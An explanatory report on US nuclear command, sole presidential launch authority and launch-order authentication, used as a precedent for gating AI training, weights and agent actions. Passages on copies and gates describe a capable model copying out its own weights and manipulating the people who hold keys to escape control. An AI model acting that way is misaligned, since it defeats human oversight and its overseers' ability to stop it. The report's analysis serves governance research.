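# Nuclear command-and-control authentication as a precedent for authorizing AI actions

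## What nuclear authentication does, and what an AI version would gate

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, procedures, codes and communications links through which a government orders the use of its nuclear weapons and keeps anyone else from using them. Authentication is the part of this system used to check that an order comes from the release authority, the person or body entitled to give it, and that nobody has altered it or replayed an old one. Some writers on AI governance have looked to this system as a precedent for controlling powerful AI systems, where someone must also decide who may authorize a dangerous action and how everyone who acts on that authorization can check it.

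### The always/never problem

Nuclear command and control must meet two conflicting demands. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, wrote in his 1992 book *Guarding the Guardians* that the weapons must always explode as intended when authorized leaders order it, and must never explode when those leaders have not ordered it. In a chapter of *Governing the Bomb* (2010), a volume from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Feaver and his co-author Sharp explain what each demand requires. "Always" requires forces that survive an attack, weapons that work and communications that keep working. Together these give assured execution, the confidence that crews will carry out a valid order even under attack. "Never" requires protection against accidents and against unauthorized use, meaning use without a valid order from the release authority.

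Both halves are necessary. Feaver (2017) argued in his testimony to a US Senate committee, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, that an enemy who thinks a clever first strike could make the arsenal unusable has a strong reason to strike early in a crisis. A single unauthorized detonation might start an escalation that nobody could stop. However, fixing one half tends to weaken the other. Feaver's example is predelegation, which gives subordinates advance permission to act if stated conditions arise. It thwarts an enemy's plan to kill the leadership first, but raises the risk that a confused officer fires without cause.

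The early history of American custody shows the same tradeoff, starting from strict civilian control. Feaver and Sharp describe how a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, at first kept the weapons until civilian leaders decided to use them. This was a very strong "never" measure, but the arrangement became slow and cumbersome as the arsenal grew, and physical control passed to the military in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Civilian leaders then turned to personnel rules and, later, electronic locks to recover some of the control they had given up.

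The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* describes a solution that is perfect in theory, with controls that let the highest political authority enable the weapons only at the moment of decision. This depends on a communications link that works during a nuclear war, which no planner can guarantee. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told the same Senate hearing, published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), that the American system has to enable authorized use and prevent all other use, even during a nuclear attack.

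### One order, from president to weapon

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes what happens at the top of the chain of command if satellites report missiles heading for the United States. An officer at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon runs a secure conference between the president and whichever advisers can join. A military aide who stays nearby brings the "football", a briefcase holding preplanned strike options and communications equipment. The president chooses an option and proves his identity with a code from the "biscuit", a plastic card. The command center then sends the order to missile crews, submarines and other commands in a short coded emergency action message (EAM). On a submarine, officers open a sealed authenticator, a code card from the vessel's safe, and compare it with the code in the message (Arms Control Wonk, *Biscuits, Cookies, and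 Nuclear Bombs*, 2010). A two-person rule stops any one of them from launching alone. If the weapon or its launcher has a coded lock, the crew also needs the code that opens it. The last check is inside the warhead, where, according to Feaver's testimony, sensors block detonation unless the weapon has gone through the sequence of spin, gravity and altitude change expected in real use.

### Authorization and enabling

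The phrase "the nuclear codes" lumps together at least three things from that paragraph.

An identification code shows who is speaking. Wright (2017) explains in *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* that the letters on the president's card don't launch missiles and serve only to convince the military that the caller is the president and not, say, a Russian hacker. An authorization message gives a crew permission to act. The American version is the Emergency Action Message (EAM), and crews use the sealed authenticator to check that it is genuine. An enabling code unlocks the equipment so that the crew can act. The best-known lock of this kind is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock in or on a nuclear weapon that blocks arming until someone enters the right code.

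*Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compares nuclear-armed states and distinguishes the legal or political authority to use nuclear weapons from the physical ability to use them. In most if not all of these states, that ability sits much further down the hierarchy than the authority does.

Even insiders can easily confuse the two. General Hugh Shelton, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under President Clinton, wrote in his memoir that the president's codes once went missing for months, and that a retaliatory strike would have been impossible without them. Jeffrey Lewis, writing in Arms Control Wonk, doubts that a strike would have been impossible, because the president does not hold the codes that unlock weapons. Without the president's card, it would be very hard to persuade the next level down that an order was lawful, but a group of senior officials acting together would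 still have had the means to order a strike, even though doing so would have exceeded their authority.

Feaver has his own reason for separating authorization from enabling. In their SIPRI chapter, he and Sharp reject the common assumption that civilians control the use of the weapons if they hold the PAL codes. They argue that in many respects the codes only complicated the problem, because someone now had to decide who could have them and how to release them in a crisis. In his testimony, Feaver calls the PAL "hardware" and the rules on who has its codes and who may pass them on "software". He calls the reliability of the people enforcing those rules "wetware", and ranks it above the other two. A working lock opens for anyone who enters the correct code, even without an order, while a crew with a valid order but no code cannot use the weapon.

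Authorization and enabling also differ in how long they last. An order covers one strike and can lapse by its own terms, but enabling lasts until someone relocks the equipment or changes the code. The central worry of a War on the Rocks article on limited nuclear strikes is that the military would still hold unlock codes for further strikes after the first, when controlling escalation matters most. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) quotes a remark by General Anthony Cotton, made as head of Strategic Command, that counted knowing when to stop among the basic jobs of nuclear command.

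Stricter locks do not always increase control. Feaver describes a "paradox of control" in which the more tightly senior commanders restrict their subordinates, even at the risk of leaving them unable to do their jobs, the more reason the subordinates have to build workarounds that the commanders may not know about. Approval systems for software engineers can create the same incentive.

### Where a gate on AI could sit

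Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A network's model weights, a very large set of numbers, hold what it has learned. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) divides a model's life into development and deployment. In development, engineers design the model, train it on large amounts of data and then improve it with smaller rounds of training. In deployment, they run it for use, often as many copies at once. Training takes the most computing power, and for the largest models it can require thousands of specialized chips in one data center.

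An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools, such as by running code or sending messages, while a plain chatbot only produces text. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that agents can take the initiative and act without direct human intervention. He writes about using AI inside nuclear command, which he thinks could mislead leaders in ways they would not notice. This report addresses a different problem, which is how to use nuclear methods to control AI.

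A gate here is any point at which an AI system cannot proceed without outside approval. There are four obvious places to put one.

The earliest gate is the start of a training run, where one or more outside parties would have to agree before the chips begin work on a very large model. This gate has the firmest physical basis, because chips are tangible goods from a concentrated supply chain. Sastry and colleagues argue that authorities can detect large clusters of chips and exclude users from them, which is much harder with data, algorithms or finished models.

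Once weights exist, a gate could control loading them onto machines to run or copying them out of the building. The nuclear counterpart is custody of the warhead. A gate on training alone would not control either step. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a study of how the US government might run a single project to build AI at or above human level, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) warns that thieves could take the weights of a model in internal use. A sufficiently capable model might also copy its own weights out before training ends.

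Deploying or altering a model is another point where requiring approval makes sense. Altering a model matters as much as releasing it, because further training can change what the model will do and wider permissions change what it can reach. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts binding power over key decisions in such a project, particularly training new models and expanding a system's permissions.

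The last place for a gate is a single action by an agent, such as a payment, a deletion, or a change to a running power grid. This is the closest in form to a launch order, since somebody approves a specific act at a specific time, but it happens far more often. No US president has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, while an agent may take many actions in an afternoon. An approver who sees hundreds of requests will not treat each as momentous.

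The always/never balance also differs from gate to gate. If a training run starts a week late because an approver was unreachable, the developer loses time and money, so that gate can lean heavily toward "never". But when an agent is defending a hospital network during a cyberattack, a missing approval could mean losing the network, so the gate's designers would face something like the problem that led nuclear planners to predelegate authority.

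### Who has drawn the comparison

Analysts had applied ideas from nuclear command to cyber conflict before anyone applied them to AI training. A Carnegie Endowment chapter on cyber conflict discusses predelegation, starting from President Eisenhower's advance instructions on nuclear use, and examines whether some threats might force leaders to authorize cyber operations without knowing exactly when or how commanders would carry them out.

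Sastry and colleagues cite PALs as a precedent for multiparty control of risky AI training runs, in which the chips would start only after several parties had consented. They also devote an appendix to the analogy between computing power and uranium. They list multiparty control as one of several illustrative mechanisms, and warn that they disagree significantly among themselves over which of these, if any, would be desirable.

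Hastings-Woodhouse's model for reporting dangerous AI capabilities is CRITIC, a US system dating from 1959 that rushes urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Unlike an EAM, which sends a decision down to the people who act on it, CRITIC sends warnings up to the people who decide. A gate on AI would probably need both, since an approver who knows nothing about the model in question would only add delay.

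### Copies and crews

Two differences between warheads and AI systems bear on every device in the nuclear toolkit.

A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, whereas a stolen warhead leaves a gap that a guard can notice. Sastry and colleagues class trained models among goods that are easy to share and that one person can use without depriving another. A PAL is built into the weapon and travels with it, but a lock on a weights file does not protect an unencrypted copy. Any gate on weights therefore has to stop the first such copy from getting out, or else control something that nobody can duplicate at will, which in practice means the chips.

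An AI agent can also be both the weapon and the crew, since it receives the authorization message and acts on it. In the nuclear system, many people between the president's order and the explosion could notice that something is wrong. Feaver points out that engineers have for decades been able to build a launch system with no humans in the sequence, but every generation of strategic leaders has thought the idea foolhardy. A message forbidding an AI agent to act works only if the agent complies, whereas a code or key held by someone else works without its compliance. An AI version would therefore have to rely more on enabling than the nuclear system ever has. The agent might also manipulate the people who hold the codes or keys, a risk nuclear designers never had to plan for with warheads. Hastings-Woodhouse lists manipulation of human overseers among the ways a powerful model could escape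 control.

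## Who may order nuclear use: sole presidential authority

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and nobody else has to agree. Specialists call this sole authority. It dates from President Truman, who wanted to prevent further atomic bombings, not to make them quicker to order.

### How one person came to decide

Truman had little to do with the order to bomb Hiroshima. Knight-Boyle traces it to General Leslie Groves, director of the wartime bomb project, who drafted a directive that the secretary of war and George Marshall, the army chief of staff, approved. The directive ordered the air force to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. Groves later called Truman's part "one of noninterference".

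That changed on August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. Marshall wrote back by hand that nobody was to release it over Japan without the president's express authority. Japan had offered to surrender that morning, and Truman told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

In 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the defense secretary pressed for military custody of atomic bombs. President Truman replied that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. The weapons had no locks yet, so whoever held one could set it off. That September the National Security Council adopted NSC-30, a paper that left the decision to the president "when he considers such decision to be required". The Pentagon's 2024 report to Congress on nuclear employment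 strategy reaffirms that the decision belongs to the president.

Truman and his successors also refused to let allies limit the president's authority. When the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, asked in 1950 for a written promise of consultation, he got only a statement that Truman wished to keep him informed. President Eisenhower signed an agreement with Britain on joint decisions in 1958, but consultation still depended on the "circumstances at the time".

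Truman used the rule as a "never" measure, to hold back generals eager to use nuclear weapons. As the Soviet arsenal grew, officials came to defend it as an "always" measure, because one person can answer an attack faster than a committee can. President Kennedy said in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to have this decision, and that "history had given him this power".

### No second consent

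No American statute specifies who may order nuclear use or by what procedure (Wellerstein 2019, *NC3 Decision Making*). The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 authorizes the president only to transfer weapons from civilian to military custody, although Truman claimed that year that "by law" he alone could authorize their use. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief and gives Congress the power to declare war, and it is not obvious which of these powers covers a nuclear strike.

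No law requires the president to consult anyone before ordering nuclear use, and he can go ahead even if every adviser objects. Official policy is that the United States would consider nuclear use only in "extreme circumstances" to defend vital interests, but this is a statement of intent, as the 2026 essay *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons* notes, and does not bind the president.

William Perry, a former secretary of defense, has confirmed that the secretary's role is mainly advisory and that a determined president could bypass the secretary. Many people have believed instead that the secretary could block an order by declining to pass it on.

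### Who wakes whom

Feaver distinguishes cases where the military wakes up the president from cases where the president wakes up the military. Much of the disagreement over sole authority comes from people having different cases in mind.

If missiles appear to be on the way, the military alerts the president, who would have less than ten minutes to decide before the attack threatened his ability to respond. The case for letting one person decide is strongest in this situation, but the danger of error is also greatest. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that confidence in a warning can be very high but is almost never absolute.

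If the president initiates the call to the military, no missiles are on the way and nobody has to hurry. General Kehler told Knight-Boyle that, as head of Strategic Command, he would first have asked his own operations center what was going on and why the president was calling about nuclear weapons. He would then have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital national interests were involved. If not, that was reason to pause and talk to the president. Kehler thinks the officer who takes the call should begin by saying that the military needs more information, not by refusing.

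Weaver and Wellerstein both think it very unlikely that a president could start a nuclear war out of the blue. Weaver worries more about a president who behaves erratically during a war, when there is already a reason to discuss nuclear weapons and the legal case is easier to make. In his example, a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians could count as proportionate if planners could show that it would save 170 million Americans. Wellerstein dislikes the "crazy president" scenario because a terrible decision may come from bad judgment and bellicose advisers, and look quite orderly to the people receiving it.

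### The duty to refuse

American military law requires service members to obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones. Disobeying a lawful order in wartime can carry the death penalty, so an officer who refuses an order needs to be sure it is unlawful.

Few people could be sure whether an order was legal. A missile crew underground would know almost nothing about why it had come, and Feaver told the Senate that the military presumes orders arriving through the chain of command to be legal. That leaves the senior officers at the command center and the head of Strategic Command, who can see the warning data. They are trained in the law of armed conflict, which requires a strike to be necessary, to distinguish military targets from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm, but they are not lawyers. Lawyers review the preplanned options and would probably advise in a crisis, but the officers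 would have to act on that advice. Kehler said he could not imagine them answering an illegal order with "You got it, boss", though he said it was theoretically possible.

Wellerstein finds this less reassuring. The witnesses at the 2017 Senate hearing seemed to him to know of no formal procedure for handling a president who insists on an order. American war plans, some of them enormous, supposedly already comply with the law of armed conflict, so a strike could be judged legal and still be rash. He asks those who trust the military to stop a bad order why they would not formalize that veto. An informal veto adds uncertainty to a crisis. It also makes generals the check on an elected leader, which is close to the opposite of what Truman wanted.

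A 2026 essay on the legal site Just Security defends part of the officers' role, arguing that a military officer's job includes judging whether an operation is lawful. This is part of determining whether the operation can be done, before a civilian decides whether it should be. Another Just Security essay discusses *Trump v. United States*, the 2024 case in which the Supreme Court held presidents immune from prosecution for acts within their core constitutional powers. If that immunity covers orders given as commander in chief, which courts have not settled, the people who carry out an illegal order could be prosecuted, but the president who gave it could not.

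### Schlesinger and Milley

Senior officials have tried at least twice to add their own check on the president's authority. In 1974 James Schlesinger, President Nixon's defense secretary, was alarmed by Nixon's behavior and reportedly told commanders to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before executing a nuclear order. In another version, he gave the instruction to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and it covered the president's military orders generally. *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons* describes the record as contested.

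The case of General Mark Milley, who chaired the Joint Chiefs at the end of President Trump's first term, is better documented because he testified about it to Congress. Trump's conduct worried him, particularly after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, so he advised officers in the nuclear command system to call him if a launch order came. He also phoned his Chinese counterpart to assure him that the United States was not planning an attack.

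According to Knight-Boyle, subordinates would not have had to follow either man's instruction, and both men might have been unable to stop an order even after hearing of it. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, two national security scholars, object that a safeguard of this kind depends on military disobedience "without clear legal backing". It also works against the "always" side, because in a real attack, officers who obeyed Schlesinger would have spent part of the president's ten minutes looking for Schlesinger.

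### One decider or several

The usual argument for having one decider is speed, which matters mainly for forces that an enemy could destroy on the ground. Wellerstein discusses three other arguments. The first is that an adversary might hope to paralyze a group by killing one of its members. He accepts that this worry is serious, but suggests that a group system could revert to one person under conditions set in advance. The second is that only a single mind can be decisive enough, which he finds unconvincing. The third is that sole authority keeps the weapons under civilian control, but he observes that requiring two civilians to agree would do this just as well. Small groups, however, are prone to groupthink, and large ones may be unworkable.

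Some other nuclear states require more than one person to order nuclear use. The details are uncertain, and this account follows Wellerstein's reading as of 2019. Britain is close to the American model, in that the prime minister decides and the military has no discretion. The prime ministers of India and Pakistan hold the authority as heads of national command bodies. In France the president has half of the codes and a senior officer on his staff has the other half. In Russia the president, the defense minister and the chief of the general staff each carry a communications case, and at least two of them must authorize a strike. It is unclear whether the president has to be one of them. Israel may require both the prime minister and the defense minister, and when one politician holds both jobs, another minister fills the second role.

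China seems to require the heads of two committees to agree to nuclear use, but in 2019 the same man headed both, and a second approval adds no check when one person can give both.

### Proposed reforms

The best-known American proposal is the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, which Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced in January 2025. It would bar a president from launching a nuclear first strike without prior authorization from Congress. A related amendment from Senator Markey's office (2025) calls a first strike "a major act of war" and declares it unconstitutional unless Congress has declared war. Critics argue that the bill could intrude on the president's powers as commander in chief once a war has begun. Wellerstein adds that nobody expects Congress to approve a first strike, so bills like this one amount to an unstated no-first-use policy. The best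 reply is that the Constitution gives Congress the decision to go to war, and that if no elected legislature would approve a first strike, this is hardly a reason to leave the choice to one person.

Representative Scott Peters proposes a lighter requirement. According to PolicyRisk's summary, his *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* would, with narrow exceptions, ban spending on a first strike unless the president finds the strike to be in the country's best interests and the secretary of defense certifies that the order is valid and legal. The secretary must certify this to congressional leaders within the seven days before the strike. Knight-Boyle objects that this gives an unelected official something close to a veto. The opposite objection, that the secretary is too weak a check, is at least as strong, because the president appoints the secretary and can choose someone compliant.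 Peters's 2024 version, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–36*, largely avoided both problems by requiring the consent of the Speaker of the House instead, an elected politician whom the president does not appoint.

Betts and Waxman would require the secretary of defense to certify that the order is valid and the attorney general to certify that it is legal, except when the country is under enemy attack. Knight-Boyle foresees disputes over what counts as enemy attack. Wellerstein doubts that lawyers arguing over technicalities would prevent a rash strike. But the plan would help the officer at the command center, who could cite a missing certification instead of risking a career on their own interpretation of the law.

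Three members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter, would also require the consent of the two officials who are first and second in line to succeed the president. These are usually the vice president and the Speaker. The standard objection to requiring a second official's consent is that this person might be dead, unreachable or unpersuaded when missiles are on the way. Their plan partly addresses this by letting the president decide alone if the others cannot be reached in reasonable time. It does not resolve a disagreement among people who can all be reached, or the constitutional objection.

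All four proposals either leave retaliation unrestricted or make some exception for emergencies, so the claim that they would wreck deterrence looks overstated. The harder problems are whether the proposals are constitutional and how they would handle borderline cases. For example, Wellerstein asks whether a single failed missile from a small state, or an act of nuclear terrorism, would free a president from every check. Knight-Boyle concludes that nobody has yet found an alternative with acceptable drawbacks, and that only eliminating the weapons would remove the risk.

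### The Iran war

The United States began a bombing campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026, without authorization from Congress. In January, President Trump had told the New York Times that the only limit on his global powers was "my own morality". A week into the war, *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons* argued that nothing else would restrain him from using nuclear weapons against Iran. The essay predicted that government lawyers would accept the White House's version of the facts, as they had when they approved strikes on alleged drug boats. It also compared the wording of official nuclear policy with Trump's letter to Congress about the war, which cites "vital United States national interests". A president in this position would therefore have an answer ready for Kehler's questions.

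The debate intensified in April. Defense One's *Trump's Iran threats renew debate over war crimes, illegal orders* (2026) reported that Trump had threatened Iran's power plants and bridges, then said he was prepared for a "whole civilization" to die. RSN's *Trump Threats Cause Dilemma for US Officers* described growing fears that he might try to use a nuclear weapon. More than 100 lawyers, academics, former officials and others signed a letter of "profound concern", according to Axios' *Trump's Iran threats raise moral stakes for military members* (2026). The White House replied that Iran could avoid greater destruction by making a deal. In May, Slovic and McDermott called on Congress and senior officials to check Trump in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (2026), because they saw in him many of the psychological traits that might lead to unwise nuclear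 use.

In June the Senate joined the House in voting to end the war in Iran, the first time both chambers had done so (Murray, *Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over his war in Iran*, 2026). The votes did not stop the war, so on July 28 Representative John Larson introduced a bill to cut off its funding, asking Congress to "enforce the law" (Larson's office, *House Democrat Unveils Bill to Cut Off Funding for Trump's Iran War*, 2026). A president can order a nuclear strike and see it carried out in minutes, so a congressional check would have to work before the order reached the forces.

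The nuclear bills have not advanced. In May 2026, PolicyRisk still listed Peters's bill as introduced, and in July, Council for Livable World's *Key National Security Legislation 2025-2026* still listed Markey and Lieu's bill as pending. Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

### Genuine orders and lawful orders

Betts and Waxman's two certificates distinguish between a genuine order and a lawful one. The launch system can establish within moments that an order is genuine by checking the president's code. Whether the order is lawful depends on the target, the likely deaths, the alternatives and the state of the conflict, and the code contains no information about these. Knight-Boyle accordingly rates the chance of a launch without a presidential order as extremely low, but finds that preventing an illegal or mistaken order from the president depends on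 people. Such an order would not count as unauthorized use, because the president is the release authority.

A digital signature on an approval to train or release an AI model would have the same limit. It could prove which official gave the approval and that nobody had altered it since, but it would not show whether the approval was reckless.

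## How a launch order is authenticated

An American launch order is authenticated twice. A command center first checks that the order comes from the president, and the crews then check the message they receive. The two checks use different codes, and nothing on the president's card reaches the crews. A crew whose codes match therefore knows only that the sender had the command center's codes, and has to trust that the people there checked the president.

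### The president's card

*Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair 2018) describes the first check. While the president talks to his advisers, a team in the Pentagon's command center listens and begins to prepare an order. When he announces his choice, the team asks him for the Gold Code, which is on a card called the biscuit. Checking his answer takes a few seconds.

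The biscuit is roughly the size of an index card. Wright says it carries a list of codes and the president must give the right one, so a thief would need to know which code to read out. According to Knight-Boyle, a machine at the National Security Agency, the US code-making and eavesdropping agency, generates a new random code every day. Some presidents carry the card themselves and others leave it in the football. Specialists disagree even on simple details such as what the football contains. Knight-Boyle lists secure communications equipment among its contents, but Blair says it holds none.

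The biscuit protects against an impostor on the line. As far as the public accounts show, the code is the same whichever strike option the president picks, so it does not protect the rest of the conversation. For that, the command center depends on a secure line and on several people hearing the same words. Blair favors Betts and Waxman's proposal for a certificate from the secretary of defense, partly because he worries that hackers could fake both a presidential command and its code.

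### From the command center to the crews

The command center then turns the president's choice into an emergency action message (EAM). Knight-Boyle and Blair list the same four parts: the war plan, the time to begin, the codes that unlock the weapons, and an authentication code for the crews to check. Only the command centers hold the codes that go into this message.

Knight-Boyle writes that the launch order is reportedly about 150 characters long. Blair calls it shorter than a tweet, writing when the limit was 280 characters. In an earlier paper hosted by Princeton University, he called it the length of a tweet, when the limit was 140. These figures are roughly consistent.

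Radio hobbyists' observations of EAMs differ from this description. The US military also broadcasts EAMs on shortwave, where anyone with a suitable receiver can hear them read out as strings of characters. *Minuteman III ICBM Test Launches & HFGCS EAM Activity* (2026), a page from the volunteer monitoring project NEET INTEL, reports that most are exactly 30 characters long, though a few run to 268. One group of prefixes, almost always attached to long messages, appeared at about 3.6 times its usual rate in the three days before Minuteman test launches. NEET INTEL presents this as a correlation only, and one of the busiest periods also coincided with a large command exercise. The most likely explanation for the mismatch is that the military uses EAMs for much besides launch orders. Listeners cannot read the contents, so they cannot tell how long a real launch order would be.

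The government classifies the exact layout of a launch order, the length of its codes and how they are generated. Everything above comes from former insiders, journalists and people who monitor military radio.

The crews' side of the exchange is better known. At Delta One, a former Minuteman launch center now run by the National Park Service, an alarm would have sounded and the two officers would have heard a coded message over a loudspeaker. They would have checked it against a sealed authenticator before opening a small red safe that held the launch keys. If the codes match, a crew enters the strike plan's number into the launch computers, unlocks the missiles and turns the keys.

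The process is very quick. Knight-Boyle estimates that the command center could send the order within a minute of hearing it from the president, while Blair estimates a couple of minutes. A Minuteman crew then needs little more than a minute to complete its checklist.

Submarines may be slower to act on an unexpected launch order. Blair writes that if an order arrived without any earlier rise in alert, the boats would surface to confirm that it was valid. This is an exception, since the crew would already have a matching code. Apparently an unexpected order is suspicious enough that they would want confirmation as well, even though surfacing would give away the boat's position.

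### Why the order is so short

A launch order can be short because it only has to identify a plan. Planners choose the targets and weapons for each option in advance, and the recipients already have the details. Two characters, each a letter or a digit, can distinguish 1,296 plans. Minuteman missiles are aimed at the open ocean in peacetime, but their wartime targets are already stored in memory. Blair compares switching targets to changing television channels.

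Preplanning also helps the president, who may have only minutes to choose. President Carter complained that the original book of war plans was too dense for a quick decision. Officials cut it down to a simpler set of options, which a former military aide to President Clinton likened to a "Denny's breakfast menu".

Relying on preplanned options limits flexibility. Blair estimated that crews could carry out a preplanned option within minutes, but that a new one could take hours or days. Knight-Boyle's interviewees, however, said planners could put together a small strike relatively quickly. Lawyers would still have to review the new plan, and there would be no time in a crisis to design a strike with hundreds of weapons.

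Short messages also suit bad communications links. Submerged submarines are the hardest forces to reach, because seawater blocks ordinary radio. Extremely low frequency (ELF) radio can reach hundreds of meters down, but it is very slow. In 1987, Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, put its speed at about one bit per minute after error correction.

That speed would have made a digital signature impractical. A digital signature is a number that the sender computes from the message with a private key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A common modern size is 512 bits. At one bit per minute, sending the signature alone would take about eight and a half hours.

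This calculation needs a caveat, because the Navy did not plan to send full launch orders by ELF. It used ELF as a "bell ringer" to call a submarine up toward the surface to receive its real message by faster radio. A three-letter group holds about 14 bits and reportedly took 15 minutes to send, which agrees well with Carter's figure. Arms Control Wonk (2006), drawing on a reporter's account of life aboard a Trident submarine, noted that the three-letter codes did not seem to be launch authorizations. The Navy shut down its ELF transmitters in 2004.

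Very low frequency radio, which reaches submarines near the surface, is much faster. The Federation of American Scientists' *Very Low Frequency (VLF)* gives the Navy's broadcast speed as 50 baud, or about 50 bits per second if each symbol carries one bit. At that speed, a 512-bit signature would take around ten seconds to send. Length was therefore a good reason to avoid signatures on the slowest link, but it is a weak reason on the others and no reason in an AI data center, whose network can carry a signature in well under a millisecond.

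### The odds of a successful forgery

Nuclear command motivated much of the mathematical work on how short an authentication code can be before an enemy can guess it, according to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter in Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*. The central figure was Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads.

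In Simmons's model, the sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender uses the key to compute a short tag from the message and sends both. The receiver repeats the computation and accepts the message if the tags agree. The enemy knows the method but not the key, and can cheat in two ways. In an impersonation attack, the enemy sends a message without having seen a genuine one. In a substitution attack, the enemy intercepts a genuine message and replaces it with a different one. *Code-Based Message Authentication with Statistical Guarantees via Coordinate Selection and Masking* (2026), for example, still uses these definitions.

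A code can be strong against one attack and useless against the other. In Anderson's example, a commander can send two orders, "Attack Russia" and "Attack China", each as a three-digit number. Part of the key determines whether even numbers mean Russia and odd numbers China, or the reverse. The rest is a secret remainder that every genuine number must leave when divided by 337. Suppose the remainder is 12 and even means Russia. The commander can send 12 for Russia or 349 for China. An enemy who has intercepted nothing has a 1 in 337 chance of picking a number with the right remainder. But an enemy who intercepts 12 can redirect the missiles to China with certainty by adding 337, which keeps the remainder and makes the number odd.

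The solution is to make the tag depend on both the key and the order. Suppose there are 101 war plans, numbered 0 to 100, and the key is a pair of secret numbers, *a* and *b*, in the same range. The tag is the remainder when *a* × (plan number) + *b* is divided by 101. If *a* = 17 and *b* = 40, then plan 5 gives 17 × 5 + 40 = 125, so its tag is 24.

An enemy who has intercepted nothing has a 1 in 101 chance of guessing the tag for any plan. Suppose the enemy intercepts plan 5 with tag 24 and wants to change it to plan 6. The tag for plan 6 is 24 plus *a*, again taking the remainder. The interception leaves 101 of the 10,201 possible keys, one for each value of *a*, and each gives a different tag for plan 6, so the enemy's chance of guessing the right one is still 1 in 101.

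No code in Simmons's model can do better with that many keys, because of a tradeoff. To derive it, we write *K* for the number of possible keys and *T* for the number of possible tags.

- An enemy who has seen nothing can always guess a tag, so the chance of impersonation is at least 1/*T*.
- A genuine message gives away some of the key. With *T* equally likely tags, seeing one leaves *K*/*T* possible keys. The enemy can pick one of these and use it to forge a new message, so the chance of substitution is at least *T*/*K*.

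More tags make impersonation harder but substitution easier. The best compromise is to set *T* to the square root of *K*, which gives each attack a 1/√*K* chance of success. In the example, *K* is 10,201 and its square root is 101. *Authentication over Noisy Channels* (2008) explains the result as using half of the information in the key to protect against impersonation and the other half to protect against substitution.

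The bound applies when the enemy receives every message perfectly. The same paper proves that if the channel is noisy, a well-designed code can use the whole key against both attacks at once, which reduces the lowest achievable chance of deception from 1/√*K* to 1/*K*. A cautious designer would not count on the noise, since an enemy might have a better antenna than expected.

To limit a forger to about one chance in a million, these codes need only a 40-bit key and a 20-bit tag, and the tag fits in four letters or digits. The guarantee holds even against an enemy with unlimited computing power, because the enemy lacks information that no calculation can supply. A digital signature, by contrast, is safe only as long as certain mathematical problems stay too hard to solve. But the one-in-a-million chance is for a single attempt, so someone who can try thousands of times without being noticed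 has much better odds.

No public account reveals whether EAMs use a code like this. The accounts describe the sealed authenticator as a code that the crew compares with the one in the message. If that is the only check, the code does not depend on the war plan, and an enemy who could block the original message and alter the plan might get the altered version accepted, much as in the Russia and China example. Encrypting the whole message could prevent this, depending on the cipher. It would be surprising if the military had ignored the theory that Sandia's mathematicians worked out, but outsiders cannot check.

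Anyone who can check a message with a shared key can also forge one, and a longer key does not fix this. A stolen sealed authenticator card would help a thief fool every other crew with the same code, so crews keep the cards in safes that no officer can open alone. The problem would be worse for AI chips. If thousands of chips held the same secret key for checking approvals, a thief who extracted it from one chip could approve anything on all the rest. An AI system should probably use digital signatures instead of copying the nuclear method here, because each chip would then need only the public key, which cannot be used to forge approvals.

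### Replay, and why the codes change

In a replay attack, an enemy records a genuine order and sends it again later. The authentication tag is correct because the real sender computed it, so the attack works if the receiver still accepts old messages. Recording is easy, as NEET INTEL's volunteers have shown by collecting years of Emergency Action Messages (EAMs) with ordinary shortwave equipment.

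The simplest defense against reusing an old order is to use each key only once, so that the old order fails the current check. Another is to put a date or serial number inside the authenticated part of the message, so the receiver can reject old or repeated messages. The launch time in an EAM might also help, though the public accounts do not discuss this. Approvals for AI agents would need a similar safeguard, or an agent could reuse permission for one deletion to carry out another.

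A key is also secure for only a limited number of messages. In the example with 101 plans, suppose the commander sends a second order under the same key, plan 6 with tag 41. The enemy can subtract the first tag from the second to get 17, which is *a*, then work out *b* and forge any order. *Artificial-Noise-Aided Message Authentication Codes with Information-Theoretic Security* (2015) shows that every code that reaches the square-root bound fails completely once the enemy has seen two messages under one key. Designers can build codes that survive more messages, but these need more key material.

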